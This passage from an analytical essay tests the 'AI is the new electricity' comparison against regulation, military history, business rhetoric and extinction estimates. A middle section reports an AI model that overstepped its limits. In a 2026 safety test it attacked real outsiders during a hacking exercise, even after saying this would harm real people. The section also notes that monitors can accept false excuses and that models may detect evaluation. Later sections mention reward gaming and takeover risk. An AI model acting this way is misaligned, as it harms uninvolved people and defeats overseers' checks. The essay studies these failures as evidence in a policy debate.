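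Recital 110 of the Act, an explanatory passage that imposes no duties, lists the dangers the lawmakers had in mind. Many are misuses of the kind Ng discussed, such as hacking, disinformation, discrimination, invasions of privacy, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also names major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to public health, democratic processes and economic security. Some of the dangers have no equivalent in electric motors, including models that copy themselves or train other models, models that use tools to interfere with critical infrastructure, and failures of control in which a model doesn't act as people intended. Separate rules for each product wouldn't suit these risks well, because they don't have to start with a product. The Act also leaves a gap, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market,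 and AI agents have already caused incidents during testing.

### Electricity and military power

The comparison has also shaped advice on defence. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) complained that scholars repeated Ng's slogan but still analysed military AI as if it were a single invention like the aircraft carrier. They examined how electricity had changed armies and navies, and identified three features they expected AI to share.

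Electricity affected war through many uses at once. The French used searchlights during the Prussian siege of Paris in 1870–71, and by 1898 all the forts in New York harbour had generators to power them. By 1914 about half the ships in the British battle fleet could use electrical instruments to aim and fire their guns from one central position on board. The telegraph helped Prussia mobilise quickly, and in the First World War British radio intelligence tracked German submarines. Some of these improvements were small on their own, and few people in 1870 could have predicted all of them.

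Electricity also strengthened armed forces indirectly, by making the factories that supplied them more productive. The military benefits took a long time to arrive. Ding and Dafoe point to the delay Paul David found in factories, and argue that military units likewise needed new skills, equipment and ways of organising themselves.

Ding and Dafoe therefore expect the military advantage to go to countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology. Other scholars had suggested that a technology driven by private companies would spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. Russia jammed enemy radio signals in combat as early as 1904, but its electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and in Ding and Dafoe's account it never took full advantage of electrification. To check that Russia wasn't just bad at adopting anything new,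 they compared this with its record on submarines, a narrower technology.

That comparison is a sensible control, but it covers only one technology and mainly two countries, and Russia had a war and a revolution in the middle of the period. The claim about breadth has the most evidence. The claim about delay is the most likely to fail for AI, because a military can add new software to computers it already owns much faster than it can rewire a fleet.

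### "You have to use it"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used the comparison to describe a business model. In March 2026 he told an infrastructure conference that intelligence would become a utility like electricity or water, and that people would "buy it from us on a meter". Dellinger (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, thought this evoked someone unable to pay an intelligence bill. Altman said he wanted the price to be very low, and borrowed the energy industry's old promise of power "too cheap to meter", which he admitted hadn't quite worked out.

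The comparison with electricity involves regulation as well as metered billing. In much of the United States, public commissions set what a private electricity company may charge households, and the company must serve everyone in its area. Altman's remark covered the billing but not these obligations.

In September he spoke to ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, at a meeting in North Carolina. He compared a country that refused AI to one that had refused electricity a century ago, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by Noovo Info. Prokerala's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026) quotes him as saying that refusing AI would be "approximately as bad of an idea". He added that using AI was "not negotiable". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told the same meeting that AI was infrastructure, like water and roads, and that every country had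 to build it.

Language like this makes adoption sound like something that happens to a country. It treats several decisions by companies and governments as one: whether to use AI, for what, who owns it, and where the data centres go. Both speakers also had something to sell. The British science minister, Chris McDonald, told Agence France-Presse that people who run companies don't have the same responsibilities as people who run countries. Outside, protesters objected to data centres. *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that dozens of local governments in North Carolina had adopted moratoriums or tighter zoning rules.

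Electrification itself involved choices of this kind. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had mains electricity, because private companies saw little profit in long rural lines. The federal government began lending money to farmers' cooperatives to build the lines. France and Britain nationalised most of their electricity industries in the 1940s. Almost every country wanted electric power, but they disagreed about who should own it and who should get it first.

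Altman can fairly reply that he left room for such differences, since calling refusal a bad idea assumes that a country could refuse. He told the ministers that they might regulate AI differently, and that they could build data centres or rent capacity from others. Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders* quotes him promising to respect their sovereignty even where OpenAI disliked the results, because he didn't like everything people did with electricity either. He was also more worried than Huang, who urged governments not to regulate "hypothetical, theoretical harm". Altman said such worry was warranted and compared it to fire codes, which were introduced after great cities were destroyed and apply to a building whatever its tenants do in it.

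His offer still divides the decisions much as Ng did. Countries choose the applications, while OpenAI, in his account, constrains the system enough to avoid catastrophe. A country that rents its AI has little say over those constraints, and if Ding and Dafoe are right, it may also fail to develop the industry that military strength depends on. The United States has more influence. Its government reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before release, in a process Altman called voluntary (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). The European Union can demand answers because developers want to sell there. A smaller country can ban a model from its hospitals, but it would struggle to get the model changed.

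## What the comparison hides: Maas's review and the objections about agency and risk

Ng's advice to regulate applications assumes that AI has no important effects until someone builds a product with it. This is easier to believe with the electric motor in mind than with other comparisons. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and policy, collected 55 comparisons for AI in *AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, and listed what each tends to draw policymakers' attention to.

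### Fifty-five descriptions of AI

Maas sorts the comparisons into five themes: what AI is (such as a brain, a black box or an alien), how it works (an agent, or autocomplete on steroids), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (an adviser, a weapon, a substitute for workers), and its side effects (a pollutant, a cause of global catastrophe). Maas puts "the new electricity" under uses, with fire and the internal combustion engine, as a "generally enabling technology".

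Maas argues that such descriptions can affect policy long before anyone drafts a law, starting with what engineers build. In the early 1950s Soviet campaigners condemned cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as bourgeois pseudoscience, and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the analogy between people and machines. Soviet scientists came to see computers only as "tools to think with". Their Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987, four years after the United States began a billion-dollar programme to build machines that think.

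Descriptions of a technology also influence which scholars study it, which of its problems reach officials, and which remedies those officials consider. In one of Maas's examples, which bears directly on Ng's argument, lawmakers think of AI systems as "products", so product-safety law looks like the natural fit, although it doesn't address risks that arise during development. Judges also reason by analogy, so an American court that sees a chatbot as a kind of search engine might shield its maker from liability for what it writes, while a court that sees it as an author might not.

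Maas uses the term "foundational metaphor" for a comparison so embedded in policy that people may stop noticing it is a comparison. For example, the American military described the internet for over a decade as a "space", a domain of war like land and sea, and this helped bring about US Cyber Command.

The best-known experiment that Maas cites suggests that metaphors have a real but limited influence. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on crime in an imaginary city. One version called crime a "beast" and the other called it a "virus", but both gave the same crime figures. In the first trial, readers of the "beast" version were somewhat under 20 percentage points more likely to propose policing and punishment. But as Maas points out, most readers of the "virus" version also wanted law and order. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four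 similar experiments, adding versions with no metaphor, and found no such effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, and found the effect again after allowing for this.

That is weak evidence for any claim about AI law. The participants were members of the public who saw one word in one text, whereas a senator hears many comparisons, often from people with something to gain. The institutional cases are more persuasive, but it is hard to tell whether the metaphor caused the policy or officials just used it as a convenient name for what they already wanted.

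### Maas's questions, put to electricity

According to Maas, "the new electricity" draws attention to AI's wide use across sectors, its effects on industry, and its advantages for large-scale producers. It also highlights how AI might change the value of capital relative to labour, and so affect inequality. Maas says that a metaphor can only be more or less suitable for a given purpose, and doesn't call the comparison wrong.

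The review ends with questions to ask of any comparison: which features it stresses, whether it describes them well, what other comparisons someone could have chosen, what it leaves out, and what it implies for regulation. Maas does not apply these questions to the electricity comparison, so the answers below are not from the review.

The comparison describes AI's breadth well. It also gives people reason to expect job losses and gains that go mostly to the owners of the new equipment, because both happened in electrified industries. In 2017, Ng feared unemployment more than anything else. It is therefore unfair to call the slogan simply cheerful, although many of the executives who repeat it are cheerful about AI.

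The comparison with electricity leaves out machine agency, an AI system's capacity to pursue a goal through many steps that no person chose individually. It also leaves out misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Electrical equipment can fail, sometimes fatally, but it doesn't look for a way around a pulled fuse, as an AI system pursuing a goal might. Comparing AI to fire or the combustion engine would leave out the same things, because neither has goals.

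The comparison suggests that AI should be regulated by the agencies that already oversee medical devices, lending and employment. It gives no obvious reason to inspect a model that is still in the laboratory. It may also be becoming a foundational metaphor. While explaining why people describe AI in so many ways, Maas calls it a "general-purpose technology" in passing, a phrase that groups AI with electricity without arguing for the likeness.

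Two other entries in Maas's list cover what the electricity comparison leaves out. Calling AI an "agent" raises the problem of delegating work when you can neither specify the whole job nor watch all of it being done. It also raises the harm that several agents may do together, and a gradual loss of human power. Calling AI a "driver of global catastrophic or existential risk" raises the questions of whether its values match ours and whether to pause its development. Both terms leave things out too. For example, someone who thinks only about catastrophe may have little to say about a biased loan program, which Ng's approach handles well.

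Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reject comparisons of AI to either electricity or agents. They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarizes a vast amount of detail about production in one number, which buyers can act on without knowing the detail. A language model does something similar with text. In their account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

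This comparison reveals several problems that the comparison with electricity doesn't. Summaries lose information, and the loss can be dangerous. Farrell and colleagues argue that before the 2008 crisis, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market. Models are most accurate on common cases, so they may make culture more uniform. Writers and the companies that distribute their work need each other but have opposing interests over price. Past societies dealt with such problems through sustained efforts to create new institutions, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks.

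Farrell and colleagues are less convincing when they say that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that scaling won't change this. They allowed that some other artificial system might one day have an agent's abilities, but thought no existing system was close. Developers have since built agents out of large models. The comparison with markets still helps explain where a model's knowledge comes from and who profits from it, but it is much less useful for predicting what a model will do when it is given a goal and tools and left unsupervised.

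### A test in July 2026

The objection about agency is that current in a wire doesn't pursue goals, and some AI systems do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a clear case in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attempt did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*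 (2026).

People had set the goal, but nobody chose these steps or wanted them, and the model didn't need to be conscious to take them.

One possible excuse is that the model mistook the outside world for part of the exercise. In August the institute's researchers were not yet sure how far it had done so, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then tested the idea in simulations without internet access, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). A model on a long task periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the target.

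As the evidence mounted, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked just as often. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. It also frequently gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people.

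The newest Anthropic model in the comparison, Opus 5.5, produced no attacks to analyse. Training may have helped, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because the model more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. The 9 runs in 43 show that such behaviour can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would see it, because the original incident also happened under unusually permissive conditions.

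This happened in testing, which is important for Ng's distinction between technology and application because he counted testing as technology and wanted the law to leave it alone. In a statement summarised in MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the institute drew nearly the opposite lesson, saying that harm can come from agents that exceed their authority in research settings as well as from people who misuse models.

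A defender of Ng could reasonably answer that a model becomes an application as soon as someone gives it tools, a task and an internet connection. But by that definition, many applications are inside laboratories, where a regulator who waits for a product to go on sale won't find them. A defender could also point out that experimental motors have injured people, and that workplace law covers this. But a faulty motor injures people standing near it, while the model reached strangers who didn't know about the test.

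Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, had made a similar argument to the senators at the same forum as Ng. Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that upcoming general AI systems "are different", so governments couldn't rely on the methods of the last fifty years.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

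Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* is the fullest reply to people who think AI departs from the pattern of earlier technologies. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should stay in control of, and that doing so requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean minor.

Part of their case is that if powerful AI spreads slowly, institutions will have time to notice problems and correct them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, such as the language model, from building products on it, such as a code editor, and from people changing how they work, which is slow. The essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted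 for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

The rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is about control. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI. They want developers to borrow methods from ordinary safety engineering, including monitoring, audits, automatic cut-offs, and limiting a system's access to what its task needs. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They would prepare for many kinds of trouble by making society more resilient.

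The July test partly supports them, because AISI responded with this kind of engineering, including better isolation and monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues call such work essential whatever a model's intentions. But they also report that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept a false excuse, and that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident for this reason. So control may need some technical progress, though perhaps not a breakthrough.

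Slow diffusion does not protect against accidents of this type, because the spread of AI through offices and hospitals does not affect what one model does in a few dozen test runs. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical argument is strong on wages and productivity, where the effect depends on millions of people changing their habits, but weak on any harm that a single system can cause.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply by the blogger oliviahelens that overlaps with an earlier one by the writer Scott Alexander, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be entirely right about diffusion. But it argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, and that a gradual change can still be unlike any before it. Electricity may show that general-purpose technologies take time to reshape an economy, but it doesn't show that AI belongs in the same class, since earlier tools assisted human thought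 and AI can replace it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* also disputes the claim that people working with AI will always be at least as capable as AI alone. Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the best computer. The essay says the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines have won at chess, but they attribute this to speed and think that in many other areas people already perform close to the limit of what is possible. The essay's counterexample is predicting the shapes of proteins, where human methods had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90. The theorems that AI proved in 2026 are further evidence against their view. AI's greater ability doesn't settle who will be in control, because an owner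 can switch off a chess program that plays far better than he does. But it does make human checking a weaker safeguard, since a checker who can't follow the work can only approve or refuse it.

A reviewer at Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, has a different worry about the essay. The reviewer says its case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation, and expects people to misread the catchy title. Ng's slogan has been misread in a similar way, with executives using a forecast about industry as a reason to adopt their products.

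### One in ten million

Ng reached his figure for the risk of extinction within a century through a sample calculation in his Senate statement. He broke the event into steps and gave each a probability:

- A: one of the world's top AI systems goes wrong and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000).
- B: the other leading AI systems fail to identify it and raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1 in 100).
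- C: it gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps through nuclear weapons (less than 1 in 100).

Multiplying these gives 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10 million. Ng noted that at that rate, the expected wait for such an extinction would be about a billion years. He called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable.

The method is sound, provided that each later figure assumes the earlier steps have already happened:

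P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

This condition matters a great deal. A leading AI system might generally be very likely to catch a rogue one, but if a rogue system exists, its developers' methods have failed. Rival developers use similar methods, so the systems that should raise the alarm may have the same fault. Järviniemi and colleagues found flaws in models from more than one company, so this worry is not only theoretical. Similarly, a system that has already escaped detection by its rivals is probably unusually capable, which makes the last step easier.

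If B and C each had a probability of one half under these conditions, the result would be 1/1,000 (Ng's figure for the first step) × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 4,000. That is 2,500 times his overall figure. The halves are invented, so the result is not an estimate of the risk, but it shows how much Ng's reassurance depends on two numbers that he supported with a sentence or two each.

Ng justified his first number partly by saying that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. But Mythos 5 could often say, when asked, that an attack would harm someone, and it attacked in the same situation. Knowing what people want doesn't ensure that a system will act on it. Still, overstepping in a hacking exercise is very far from setting out to kill everybody, and the test doesn't show whether 1 in 1,000 is too low. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction.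 A full estimate would have to add the others, including deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of control with no single rogue system.

Ng has not changed his view. In September 2026, responding to a wave of alarm that followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation, he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He said the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to influence regulation, as it had earlier in the boom. Constantin wrote, however, that the outlet's own reporting had found people imitating one another, not a coordinated campaign.

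Some of the people who build these systems disagree with him completely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a shorter timeline. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. A takeover need not kill everyone, so he and Hubinger are not describing quite the same event.

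Hubinger's estimate is at least a million times Ng's and covers a period a tenth as long. There is no record of past extinctions by AI to check either figure against, and counting experts won't settle the disagreement. Neither will examining motives, since Hubinger works for a company that Ng would say profits from fear, while Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies and would gain from lighter rules. Ng's proposal to argue about one step at a time is more promising. Researchers can now measure part of the first step by testing how often models break limits they can state. They have much less evidence about the other two steps, and even the first is getting harder to measure because newer models can pick up signs that they are being tested.
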